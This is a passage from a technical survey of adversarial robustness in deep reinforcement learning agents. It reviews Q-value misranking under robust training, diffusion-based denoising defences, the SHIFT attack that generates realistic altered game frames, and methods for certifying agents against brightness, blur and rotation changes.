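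Korkmaz concludes that robust training gives random values to the actions other than the preferred one. Random values would make the second and last choices about equally harmful, but the second choice was consistently more harmful. SA-DQN's penalty may explain this, because it lowers the Q-value of whichever action comes closest to overtaking the preferred one. That is often the true second-best action, which could then end up ranked near the bottom.

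The test is limited because the losses also depend on how well each agent recovers from unfamiliar situations. A Q-value accounts for only one departure from the agent's preferred play, but Korkmaz forced the agents to take their second-choice action in many states.

In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz reports the same misranking for RADIAL-DQN in RoadRunner. She also reports that RADIAL-DQN overestimates its Q-values, but Oikarinen and colleagues, who compared predictions with the rewards that followed, say that their loss causes no such bias. Korkmaz compared RADIAL-DQN's Q-values with those of a standard agent, which shows that the two agents differ but not whose values are more accurate.

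### Must a robust agent have wrong Q-values?

The 2026 paper proves that robustness and accurate Q-values can conflict. In Korkmaz's first example, two states are a distance of 1 apart. The true values of the two actions are ε/10 and 0 in the first state, and 0.8 and 1 in the second. If Q-values must change linearly between the states and are accurate at both, the actions tie at a distance of ε/(2 + ε) from the first state, which is inside the ball of radius ε. Raising the first state's values to 0.8 and 0.7 makes the agent robust for any ε below 0.1. But at ε = 0.05, the new estimate for the better action is 160 times its true value of 0.005.

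The conflict arises because the network is restricted to be linear and the two actions have nearly equal values in the first state. A more flexible network could output the correct values in both states and still rank the two actions the same way throughout the small ball.

A second proof shows how the penalty can reorder actions. In Korkmaz's example, three actions have true values of 1, 0.12 and 0.10. Increasing the first and third by 10 per cent and reducing the second by 10 per cent gives 1.1, 0.108 and 0.11. This reverses the order of the second and third actions, but it lowers the total training loss because the gap between the highest value and the next highest is larger.

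Korkmaz's version of the penalty has a weight of 1 and decreases without limit as the lead grows, whereas the original SA-DQN penalty has a far smaller weight and stops decreasing once the lead reaches a set margin. At a weight of 0.01, the change in this example would raise the total loss, although a smaller change could still swap the ranking of two actions whose true values were closer together. The theorem shows that misranking can occur but doesn't establish how often it occurs in Atari.

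Li and colleagues prove a result that points the other way. They define a Bellman equation for an agent under attack:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, the action preferred at ŝ′) ]

If the truly best action is the same throughout each ball, as they assume, the minimum is that action's value. The optimal Q-values then satisfy both this equation and the ordinary Bellman equation for every action. Under this assumption, robustness doesn't require distorting the Q-values, so the misranking in trained agents would come from the training method.

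Misranking could do harm outside the ball because an agent that abandons its first choice when the screen is brighter is likely to take its second. In BankHeist, the robust agent lost 2.4 times as much as the standard agent when it took its second choice. If losses grew in proportion to the number of changed actions, the robust agent would lose less overall only if it changed its action less than about 43 per cent as often as the standard agent.

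Korkmaz didn't measure which actions replace the preferred one under brightness or blur, so the link between misranked actions and those failures is only a correlation. RADIAL-DQN's results in RoadRunner are evidence against a strong link, because it misranks its non-preferred actions there but kept 89 per cent of its score under PGD at 3/255, where the standard agent scored 0.

### Changing the training loss

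The clearest causal evidence about training comes from Oikarinen and colleagues, who varied RADIAL's loss while keeping the radius at 1/255 and got agents that performed very differently outside the ball. The usual loss penalises overlapping bounds. One alternative penalises an upper bound on the ordinary training error over the whole ball, along with changes in the Q-values of the other actions. In RoadRunner, the agent trained with this alternative scored 40,815 without an attack, 4,240 under PGD at 1/255 and 0 at 3/255, while the agent trained with the usual loss scored 39,560 at 3/255.

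In Freeway, the agent trained with the alternative loss scored 21.75 at every radius and had a certification rate of 1.000. It may have become robust by learning to take the same action regardless of what is on the screen.

The RADIAL loss is zero if the action taken during training has the lowest Q-value, so in another variant Oikarinen and colleagues added a matching penalty for actions ranked above the one taken. Under PGD at 5/255, this agent lost 1.5 per cent of its score in BankHeist, compared with 12 per cent for the usual version. In RoadRunner it lost 39 per cent instead of 46, but its score without an attack was 22 per cent lower than the usual version's. They suspect the stricter penalty makes it harder to correct wrong Q-values later in training.

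The margin also affects robustness. Without a margin, RADIAL-DQN was less robust than intended. In BankHeist, halving the usual margin increased the loss at 5/255 from 12 to 17 per cent.

Oikarinen and colleagues' results show that the loss affects robustness to larger attacks. They tested all these variants only with PGD, so the results don't show whether the loss also affects robustness to brightness changes or blur. Running the brightness and blur tests on the same variants would test this directly. Measuring each variant's frequency response and action rankings as well would show whether either changes along with the damage.

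## Attacks that change what the image shows

A frame of Pong with a little noise on every pixel still shows the ball in the same place. An attacker could instead show the agent a clean frame with the ball somewhere else. Sun and colleagues built an attack of this kind called SHIFT. They argue that recent defences look strong because researchers test them with noise that barely changes what an image shows, even when every pixel may change by up to 15 grey levels. They are referring mainly to defences that clean each image before the agent acts on it.

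### Removing the noise first

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) introduced DP-DQN, which cleans frames with a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to estimate the random noise in an image. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the estimated noise in small steps. DP-DQN starts from the observed frame instead and runs only a few of these steps.

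Cleaning frames with a diffusion model works because pixel noise produces frames that the game never shows. Pong, for example, has a white bar with a constant grey value of 236. A PGD attack at 15/255 can shift the bar's pixels to anywhere between 221 and 251, and a model trained on ordinary play tends to move them back toward 236.

DP-DQN makes four cleaned versions of each frame and takes

a = the action with the highest worst-case value, min over cleaned frames m of Q(m, a)

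CARRL applies the same rule to the whole perturbation ball. An agent that considers only four plausible frames can be less cautious, but it has no certificate because the true frame may not be among them.

The table gives Sun and Zheng's scores without an attack, then under PGD at 3/255 and 15/255. All the robust agents trained at 1/255.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
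| SA-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 / −20.8 | 30.0 / 30.0 / 0.0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 21.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 / −21.0 | 31.2 / 31.4 / 21.6 |
| DP-DQN | 19.9 / 19.8 / 19.7 | 28.8 / 29.0 / 28.9 |

At 15/255, only DP-DQN still plays well. Two other agents score 21.6 in Freeway, but Sun and Zheng explain that an agent earns about 21 there by always moving forward, whatever is on the screen, so these scores don't reflect partial robustness. Their explanation confirms the suspicion about similar scores in earlier experiments.

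Sun and Zheng tested the same trained DP-DQN agent throughout, but they ran 10 cleaning steps at the smaller radii and 30 at 15/255. The number of steps therefore varied with the size of the attack, although they describe DP-DQN as independent of it. Extra steps did no harm in Freeway, so 30 steps might have worked everywhere. Speed is a larger drawback. DP-DQN processed 6.6 frames per second in Pong, compared with 502 for SA-DQN and 93 for a faster version of DP-DQN with a simplified diffusion model.

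Denoising provides most of the protection in Pong. Against the learned attacker PA-AD at 15/255, a standard DQN with only a denoiser added scored 18.8, compared with 19.3 for DP-DQN.

### Denoising under brightness, blur and rotation

Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, proposed a denoiser that estimates the current state from the noisy observation, the agent's last action and the states it has already denoised. They designed it for agents that learn from recorded data and receive physical measurements, but Sun and colleagues applied it to images with a history of four frames.

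In Pong, DMBP is much more robust than SA-DQN to small natural image changes. It scored 20.0 under the brightness and contrast change, 20.0 under blur, 14.6 under a one-degree rotation and 17.8 under a one-pixel shift. Its advantage was smaller in Freeway, where it scored between 27.2 and 33.2. The denoiser was trained only on clean frames, with no examples of these changes.

Sun and colleagues also tested Korkmaz's stronger Pong settings after training the denoiser further on randomly rotated and shifted frames. DMBP then scored 20.0 under a 3 degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. They report no scores at these settings without the extra training, so it is unclear how well the original denoiser would handle them.

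### How SHIFT alters the content

The main example in the SHIFT paper is a simulated car approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on it. PGD at 15/255 makes the picture visibly grainy but leaves the pedestrian in place. SHIFT can produce a clean picture of the same street with nobody on the crossing.

SHIFT's diffusion model learns from ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT does the following:

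1. Start from random noise and remove it in five steps, using the history to make the result a plausible next frame.
2. At each step, adjust the image so that the agent chooses an action with a low Q-value in the true state.
3. Adjust the image again to make it look more like an ordinary frame.

Step 2 reduces Q(s, π(ŝ)), where π(ŝ) is the action the agent chooses when it sees the false image ŝ. The attacker evaluates that action at the true state s because that is where the action takes effect. In step 3, SHIFT uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary frames rebuilds strange ones badly, and SHIFT reduces the error in rebuilding ŝ.

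The attacker must see the true frames in real time, have access to the agent's network and know its defences. Producing a false frame takes about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as PGD.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so it keeps most of the current scene and changes a detail, such as removing the pedestrian or adding a car in Freeway. SHIFT-I uses the false frames it has already shown, so its imaginary game drifts away from the real one. In the imaginary game, the car may already have passed the crossing.

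### Content, history and faithfulness

Sun and colleagues define three properties of an attack, starting from the set of valid frames, which are those the game can actually produce.

An attack makes a **semantic change** if the valid frame nearest to the false image differs from the true frame. Moving the ball in Pong is a semantic change, and so is moving a car in a distant lane of Freeway, even if the agent's best action stays the same. Light noise on a Pong frame usually isn't, because the nearest valid frame is still the true one.

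A false image is **aligned with history** if its nearest valid frame could follow the last few frames the agent observed. An image in which a pedestrian has vanished since the previous frame does not meet this condition.

The observations are **faithful to the true trajectory** if they stay close to the true frames over the last k steps:

Σ over the last k steps of ‖ observed frame − true frame ‖₂ ≤ δ

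Small PGD attacks stay close to the true frames and are consistent over time, but they don't change the content. SHIFT-O changes the content and stays close to the true frames but loses some consistency over time, while SHIFT-I is consistent over time but departs from the true game. Sun and colleagues call this a trilemma for the attacks they compared, and they leave open whether a better attack could combine all three properties.

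They can't compute these definitions exactly for Atari, so they rely on substitutes. The next table shows results against DP-DQN in Freeway.

| Attack | Score | Steps with a changed action | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.035 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 0.074 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.0008 |
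| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.018 |

PGD changes few of DP-DQN's actions, as expected from Sun and colleagues' argument. But rotation changes more actions than SHIFT-O does and lowers the agent's score less. SHIFT-O's larger effect on the score must come from which actions it changes and when, since step 2 searches for harmful ones.

The perceptual distances support the claim that SHIFT-O is hard to see. The evidence for realism is weaker, because Sun and colleagues measure it with the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which SHIFT itself reduces.

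### Scores under SHIFT

Sun and colleagues ran tests on four Atari games, the shooter Doom, and the driving simulator AirSim. The table lists scores under SHIFT-O first and SHIFT-I second, with an attack at every step. They did not test RADIAL-DQN.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 680 | 13,500 | 75 | 40.3 |
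| Standard DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −354 / −318 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 3 / 0 | 480 / 0 | −375 / −337 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 6 / 0 | 120 / 0 | −300 / −310 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 12 / 0 | 1,100 / 260 | −335 / −336 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 15 / 0 | 220 / 0 | −116 / −303 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
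| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20 / 0 | 240 / 0 | −185 / −302 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Every agent loses most of its score in every environment except Freeway, where always moving forward earns about 21. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN score close to 21 there under both versions of SHIFT, so they may be ignoring the images. DP-DQN scores only half as much under SHIFT-I, so it does worse using the false images than it would if it ignored them and always moved forward.

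SHIFT can also attack only a quarter of the steps, choosing those where the highest and lowest Q-values differ most. When SHIFT-O did this in RoadRunner, the standard DQN scored 160 points, WocaR-DQN 1,080 and SA-DQN 2,820. Regularised training thus gave some protection even against a change of content, though SA-DQN scored only a fifth of what the standard agent did without an attack. SA-DQN also beat the standard DQN in Freeway, by 27.6 to 19.6, but there Sun and colleagues had set step 2 to push harder against the standard agent. In AirSim, the standard agent did better, scoring 20.8 to SA-DQN's 6.7. The paper gives no clean scores for the robust agents in AirSim, so SA-DQN may have driven worse even without an attack.

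Attacking a quarter of the steps means something different for SHIFT-I, which keeps showing the imaginary game between attacks and only stops steering it towards harmful actions. The agent therefore doesn't see the true screen again. In Freeway, this lighter steering did more damage than steering at every step. DP-DQN scored 7.4 instead of 10.6, and the standard DQN 6.2 instead of 12.2. Cutting the agent off from the real game may therefore cause most of the harm. Showing the agent a recording of an unrelated game would be a useful comparison, since the recording would also be realistic and consistent, but Sun and colleagues don't report such a test.

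### A correct picture of a different state

More robust training can't solve the problem of an attacker who replaces the image with a correct picture of another state. Suppose a car's camera shows an empty crossing. The car should drive on if the crossing is empty, but brake if an attacker has removed a pedestrian from the image. The image is the same in both cases, so an agent that acts on the image alone must respond the same way.

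The best choice depends on how likely an attack is. If unnecessary braking has a penalty of 1 and a collision has a penalty of 100, braking is better when the probability of a hidden pedestrian is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The car can't determine this probability from the image. Pong doesn't have a safe option like braking, because a paddle that should go up for one ball position may need to go down for the other.

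Training on a larger perturbation ball makes this worse. If the ball around the pedestrian image were wide enough to contain the image of the empty crossing, training would push the network to choose the same action for both, and the car would either brake at empty crossings or drive at pedestrians. The consistency assumption behind CAR-DQN rules this case out.

### What memory can add

Earlier frames can help because pedestrians don't vanish and balls don't jump. Sun and Zheng's second agent, BP-DQN, uses this kind of information. It keeps a set of states it might be in, called its belief, and in principle updates it as follows:

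new belief = states reachable from the old belief by the last action ∩ ball around the new observation

Suppose a robot in a corridor has a position reading that can be wrong by up to 0.5. It reads 5.0, so the robot is between 4.5 and 5.5. After it moves 0.5 to the right, it must be between 5.0 and 6.0. If the next reading is 5.0 again, that reading alone allows 4.5 to 5.5, but combined with the earlier reading and the move, it leaves only 5.0 to 5.5.

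Sun and Zheng tested this idea in a maze where the agent observes its two coordinates, so most false readings are valid positions elsewhere. The agent gains 200 points for gold and loses 50 for a bomb and 1 for each step. Because the exact belief is hard to compute, a recurrent network supplies 30 guesses of the true position, and BP-DQN takes the action with the highest worst-case value across them. Under a PGD attack that could shift each coordinate by 0.5, BP-DQN scored 176, while the standard DQN scored −53, WocaR-DQN −63, RADIAL-DQN −96 and SA-DQN −100. A version that used the network's guess without the worst-case choice scored 46.

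These results show that history helps, but they aren't a fair test of the regularised agents, because those agents' training had failed. Without an attack, SA-DQN scored 21, WocaR-DQN −63 and RADIAL-DQN −100, compared with 157 for the standard DQN.

Sun and Zheng considered that this belief method needed too much computation for 84 by 84 images. In 2024 they also suggested that attacks on the meaning of Atari frames would be a natural next step, and that a defence might need both denoising and memory. DMBP combines the two, but its four-frame memory was not enough to win at Pong under SHIFT-O.

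SHIFT-I is harder still, because each false frame follows from the previous ones, so the frames in the agent's memory are consistent with the one it sees now. Sun and colleagues point out that a single true frame could reveal the difference from the real game, but the attack may already have caused harm by then.

They also tried to detect SHIFT automatically. Two detectors that look for unusual changes between consecutive frames caught PGD at 15/255 but missed both versions of SHIFT. A third, which looks for traces of diffusion models, detected more than 95 per cent of ordinary generated frames but fewer than 5 per cent of SHIFT's. None of the three was trained on examples of SHIFT or checked whether objects moved as the game's rules allow, so a detector designed for this attack might do better.

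### Changing the world instead of the picture

An attacker can also move objects in the environment without tampering with the agent's observations. The agent then sees the scene accurately, but the best action may have changed. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, the attacker makes up to three small changes to a simulated kitchen before a game of Overcooked begins, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Each change must be one that could occur in normal play.

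The agents trained with PPO, so the results don't measure Q-networks directly. The table gives scores averaged over six kitchens. The standard agent got extra training so that its total matched that of the defended agents.

| Training | Unchanged kitchen | Kitchen chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 374 | 18 |
| RADIAL, radius up to 1/255 | 248 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 129 |
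| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 164 |

RADIAL's gain over standard training held in five of the six attacked kitchens, but simply varying the starting kitchen worked much better.

Boosted Adversarial Training, the paper's own method, first teaches the agent to behave in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original. The match is deliberately loose, because an agent that behaved identically could learn to ignore the changes. The agent then practises in the altered kitchens and learns from its rewards there, which can teach it when an onion on the counter requires a different move.

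## Certifying brightness, blur and rotation directly

A certificate can cover every version of a frame that a brightness control could produce, or every rotation up to five degrees, instead of a ball. Oikarinen and colleagues write that RADIAL would be easy to extend to such changes with techniques from image-classifier research. This is mostly right for brightness, but the interval bounds that RADIAL normally trains with would lose much of the benefit. Rotation takes far more computation. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published certificate over brightness, blur or rotation settings for a Q-network.

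### Brightness and contrast as two inputs

A change in brightness and contrast turns each pixel x into ax + b, with the same a and b across the whole frame. One way to certify robustness to this change is to find the largest change any pixel could undergo and certify a ball of that radius. The ball contains every changed frame, but also images in which some pixels brighten while others darken, which no brightness control can produce.

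The other way is to treat a and b as the only inputs. In the two-pixel network, both pixels are 0.5 and the gap between the Q-values is x₁ − 0.5x₂. Both pixels become 0.5a + b, so

gap = (0.5a + b) − 0.5 · (0.5a + b) = 0.25a + 0.5b

With a fixed at 1 and b anywhere between −β and β, the two approaches give these results:

| Largest shift β | Smallest gap in the ball | Smallest gap over b |
|---|---|---|
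| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.40 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The ball certificate fails for shifts above about 0.167, while certifying over b directly works for any shift below 0.5. If a can also vary between 0.8 and 1.2, the ball needs a radius of β + 0.1, so its certificate works only for shifts below 0.067. Certifying over a and b directly works for shifts below 0.4, because the smallest gap, 0.2 − 0.5β, is positive in that range.

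Real screens also cut off values below black and above white. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, showed that one extra ReLU layer in front of the network can represent this:

new pixel = ReLU(ax + b) − ReLU(ax + b − 1)

A pixel of 0.9 with a = 1 and b = 0.2 becomes 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, which is white. The original pixels are now fixed numbers inside the extra layer, and standard verification software can bound the enlarged network. For a DQN, the procedure would be:

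1. Build the extra layer from the current frame.
2. Choose ranges for a and b. To include the BankHeist setting that Korkmaz tested, a could run from 1 to 1.2 and b from 0 to 40/255.
3. Bound the difference between the preferred action's Q-value and each of the others over these ranges.
4. If a bound isn't positive, split the ranges into smaller rectangles and repeat step 3 on each.

Splitting is practical because there are only two inputs. Cutting each range into ten parts gives 100 rectangles, whereas halving the range of every pixel in an 84 by 84 frame gives 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ boxes.

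RADIAL's overlap penalty and SA-DQN's hinge penalty both need bounds on the Q-values, and training could compute these bounds over the ranges of a and b instead of over the ball. Interval bound propagation is a poor choice because, after the extra layer, it keeps a separate interval for each pixel and ignores that all pixels share the same a and b. In the two-pixel network, it would fail at 0.167 again. A linear relaxation preserves this shared dependence by expressing its bounds as functions of a and b. SA-DQN already trains with a relaxation of this type, so it would need fewer changes than RADIAL.

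The gain can be more than a hundredfold in larger networks. Mohapatra and colleagues certified changes in lightness, a colour setting that runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), for a classifier of small photographs. Converting the change to a ball certified an average shift of only 0.00043. Using lightness as the input raised the average to 0.047, and splitting the range raised it to 0.244. A grid search found shifts averaging 0.263 that fooled the classifier, so the certificates were close to the best possible. These averages come from 200 images, each tested against a randomly chosen wrong label.

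A plain brightness shift on an Atari screen is even easier to certify. Grey levels are whole numbers, so a program can check every shift from 1 to 20 levels by running the network on 20 shifted images and comparing the actions. Doing this on each frame of an SA-DQN game would directly test Korkmaz's claim that adversarially trained agents fail at shifts between 3.1 and 20.

### Blur and compression

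An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, give it a single strength z:

new image = (1 − z) · original + z · fully blurred image

If a pixel is 0.9 and its neighbourhood averages 0.3, blurring by an amount z changes the pixel to 0.9 − 0.6z. This is linear in z, so the extra layer represents the blur exactly, with z as its only input.

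On networks that recognise handwritten digits, Brückner and Lomuscio certified 44 of 45 cases for every strength of a 3 by 3 box blur, but only 9 of 45 for a 9 by 9 blur. On a much larger network for small photographs, they certified 32 and 10 of 50 cases. The software found an image that fooled the network in every remaining case, so loose bounds didn't cause the failures. An older method, which allows each pixel to take any value between the darkest and brightest of its neighbours independently of the other pixels, certified none of the cases.

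The median blur in the Atari tests replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, not a weighted average, and its only setting is the block size. Block sizes are whole numbers, so *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) handles such filters by listing every possible output. An 84 by 84 frame has 83 block sizes from 2 by 2 upwards, so checking them all takes 83 runs of the network. Whole-pixel shifts can also be listed in full. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give 25 images, including the original.

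Lists stop working if the pixels can also vary before filtering, for example because of camera noise. The median then depends on which pixel has the middle value, and a verifier has to allow for every possible order of the pixel values.

Compression has a similar difficulty. Korkmaz compressed frames by converting them to JPEG, which rounds the strength of each wave in a small block of pixels to a multiple of a fixed step. Most JPEG software has about 100 quality settings, so a program could check them all for a fixed frame. But if noise is added first, a tiny change in one pixel can change how a value is rounded, which alters the whole block. Straight-line bounds approximate such jumps poorly. Neither Mohapatra and colleagues nor Brückner and Lomuscio certify compression.

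Another option is to train a second network to imitate the awkward change. *veriFIRE* (2026) does this for a wildfire detector whose sensor has a non-linear blur. The imitation network takes four inputs (two offsets, the blur's spread and the target's brightness), and a verifier bounds it together with the detector. The proof applies to the imitation, so it holds for the real sensor only if the two are close enough. *veriFIRE* describes the difference as negligible compared with the sensor's own noise.

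### Rotation

Rotation has only one input, the angle, but each pixel depends on it in a complicated way. A rotated pixel usually comes from a point between four original pixels, so the software mixes them:

new pixel = Σ original pixel · max(0, 1 − horizontal distance) · max(0, 1 − vertical distance)

The distances are measured from the point that rotates onto the new pixel. In an 84 by 84 frame, a point 30 pixels from the centre moves by about half a pixel per degree. A black pixel can therefore turn white and then black again within several degrees as a small white ball passes over it. Two straight lines that bound the pixel's value over the whole range of angles allow almost every grey value.

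Certifying a wide range of angles in one pass of a linear relaxation also faces a more basic obstacle. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that a pass that certifies a set of images also certifies every weighted average of them. The average of two rotated Pong frames shows two faint balls. The certificate must therefore cover many frames that no rotation produces, and the correct action may differ between them.

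The remedy is to split the range into small pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues needed about 40,000 pieces to get good results, so they let neighbouring pieces share part of the calculation. For one classifier of small photographs, this raised the average certified angle from 0.006 to 14.8 degrees. Grid search found failures at an average of 37.5 degrees, still far above the certified average.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present a faster method called Super-DeepG, which computes the straight lines for all pixels in parallel:

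1. Rotate the image to a few sample angles and, for each pixel, fit a line just below the sampled values and another just above them.
2. Compute how fast the difference between the pixel and each line can change with the angle.
3. Check the difference at closely spaced angles, then move the line outwards by the most it could be wrong in between.

For example, if the difference changes by at most 0.5 per degree and each check covers 0.1 degrees, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a check. Moving the line 0.025 beyond the worst checked value is then enough.

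Super-DeepG certified 98 per cent of handwritten digits for all rotations up to 30 degrees either way, at 0.4 seconds per image. The method it builds on took 211 seconds for the same result. For small photographs and rotations up to 10 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 65 per cent of images, and the network classified 74 per cent correctly without rotation. On a harder set with more classes, it certified 18 per cent for rotations up to 5 degrees. Each figure comes from 100 images.

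Super-DeepG's rate on digits fell from 98 to 86 per cent when the pieces were 6 degrees wide instead of 1. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) encloses each pixel more tightly with several joined lines. It reached 91 per cent with 6-degree pieces, but took 28 seconds per image. An image loses its certificate if even one piece fails. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021), a network passed on 82.1 per cent of the pieces for rotations up to 40 degrees, but only 15 per cent of the images passed on every piece.

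### Random values of the setting

Random smoothing can also add noise to the amount of brightness, blur or rotation instead of to each pixel. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) makes many copies of an image, each with a random amount of one of these changes, and takes the answer that wins the most votes. If an adversary brightens the image by 0.1, the copies have the same random spread, centred 0.1 higher, so the smoothing formula for pixel noise also gives a certified range for the brightness shift. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the top answer gets at least 90 per cent of the votes and the runner-up at most 10, the range is 0.4 × 1.28, or about 0.51.

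This argument works only if two changes in a row equal one larger change. Brightness shifts add up, and so do the squared radii of Gaussian blurs. Rotations almost add up too, but each one mixes pixels slightly, so TSS also bounds the mixing error between sampled angles.

The table gives the share of 500 test images that TSS classified correctly and certified at 99.9 per cent confidence. Brightness and contrast ranges are percentages of the full scale, so a brightness range of 40 per cent is 102 grey levels.

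| Change | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, no change or certificate | 98.6% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Brightness and contrast | 97.6% (±50%) | 82.4% (±40%) | 61.4% (±40%) |
| Gaussian blur, radius in pixels | 90.6% (up to 6) | 63.6% (up to 4) | 51.6% (up to 6) |
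| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |

These ranges are wide enough to include many of the Atari tests. Korkmaz's rotations were between 1.4 and 5 degrees, and her BankHeist setting raised brightness by 16 and contrast by 20 per cent. Her Riverraid setting, which more than doubled the contrast, is far outside the ranges. But a wide certified range for a photograph of a car doesn't imply a wide one for Pong, where the correct action can depend on an object a few pixels across. Better bounds also can't certify an agent that fails, and SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN collapsed at most of Korkmaz's settings. They would first need training on the relevant changes, as the TSS classifiers had.

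TSS also assumes that brightening doesn't cut off values at white. On a real screen, a pixel at 0.8 that is brightened by 0.6 stops at 1 (white), so darkening it by 0.6 leaves it at 0.4 instead of returning it to 0.8. Mohapatra and colleagues' extra ReLU layer avoids this problem.

Certification time is another obstacle for game-playing agents. TSS usually takes up to 200 seconds per small photograph. At 100 seconds per frame, certifying a 2,500-step episode would take almost three days. Super-DeepG takes 1.9 seconds per small photograph. At that rate, the episode would take about 80 minutes, though an Atari frame has more than twice as many input values as one of those photographs.

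### The nearest work on agents

The closest example for a DQN is CARRL's Pong test with a displaced ball. But CARRL's list of possible ball positions was used to choose a cautious action, not to prove that a trained agent's action stays the same. Such a list also can't cover every value of a continuous setting like a rotation angle.

In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limit how much a robot's action can change when a camera moves slightly. Their robot arm learned by imitating demonstrations, so it has no Q-values. Computing bounds for its large vision network would be too slow, and the bounds would be too loose, so they instead measure how much small camera movements change that network's output. They then train the smaller network that turns this output into actions to keep those actions nearly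 constant over changes of that size.

The final guarantee comes from running the robot's policy on many starting situations, each with a random camera position, and recording the largest change in any action for each. With 99 records, the 90th smallest is the limit, and a new case has at least a 90 per cent chance of staying within it. Training on sets of outputs lowered this limit without making the robot worse at its tasks. The guarantee covers camera positions drawn at random from a known range, so an adversary who picks the worst position could exceed the limit.

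A similar test for a DQN could record how much a random rotation reduces the gap between the two highest Q-values. It would take much less computation than bounding the whole network, but a DQN could pass the test and still fail at rare angles.

### Combined and unlisted changes

A camera can be out of focus, noisy and badly lit at once, and separate certificates for each change don't cover the combination. In the two-pixel network, a brightness shift of up to β together with independent pixel noise of up to ε leaves a gap of at least

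0.25 − 0.5β − 1.5ε

Without noise, the agent tolerates any shift below 0.5. With noise of 0.1, it tolerates only 0.2, even though 0.1 is well inside the safe ball.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on image classifiers in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*. For a range of blurs close to horizontal motion blur, one verifier certified 135 of 300 cases. When each pixel could also change by up to 0.04, or about ten grey levels, it certified only 50 and found failures in 206. TSS did better on a different combination, certifying 58.2 per cent of small photographs against combined slight blur, shifts of up to five pixels, and 10 per cent changes in brightness and contrast.

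A certificate covers only the changes on its list, but training for those changes may also help with others. The TSS classifiers trained on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts were also tested on about 20 other corruptions, such as fog, snow and frost, at the highest strength. On small photographs they scored 67.4 per cent, compared with 53.9 for a standard classifier. On large ones they scored 21.9 per cent against 18.3, but a method that trains on mixtures of random image changes and gives no certificates reached 25.7. When the brightness change on large photographs grew from 40 to 50 per cent, slightly beyond the listed range, the certified share fell by less than half a percentage point.

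### From certified actions to certified reward

As with the ball, if a game is deterministic and every action in an episode is certified over the brightness range, the total reward is certified over that range too. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that an agent can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up. This can't happen if no action changes, but it can if the guarantee only limits the size of each change, as it does for the robot arm. All the tools the survey lists for convolutional networks, the kind that play Atari, check one decision at a time.

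Ordinary image changes are easier to certify than attacks in one respect. An adversary can choose a new perturbation at every step, but a badly adjusted screen stays equally bright for the whole episode, so each pair of a and b leads to exactly one game. A program could divide the ranges of a and b into rectangles, play one game for each, and check at every step that the action is the same throughout the rectangle. If the check fails, the program would split that rectangle and continue. Different parts of the range could then lead to different games, and the lowest score among them would be a certified reward.

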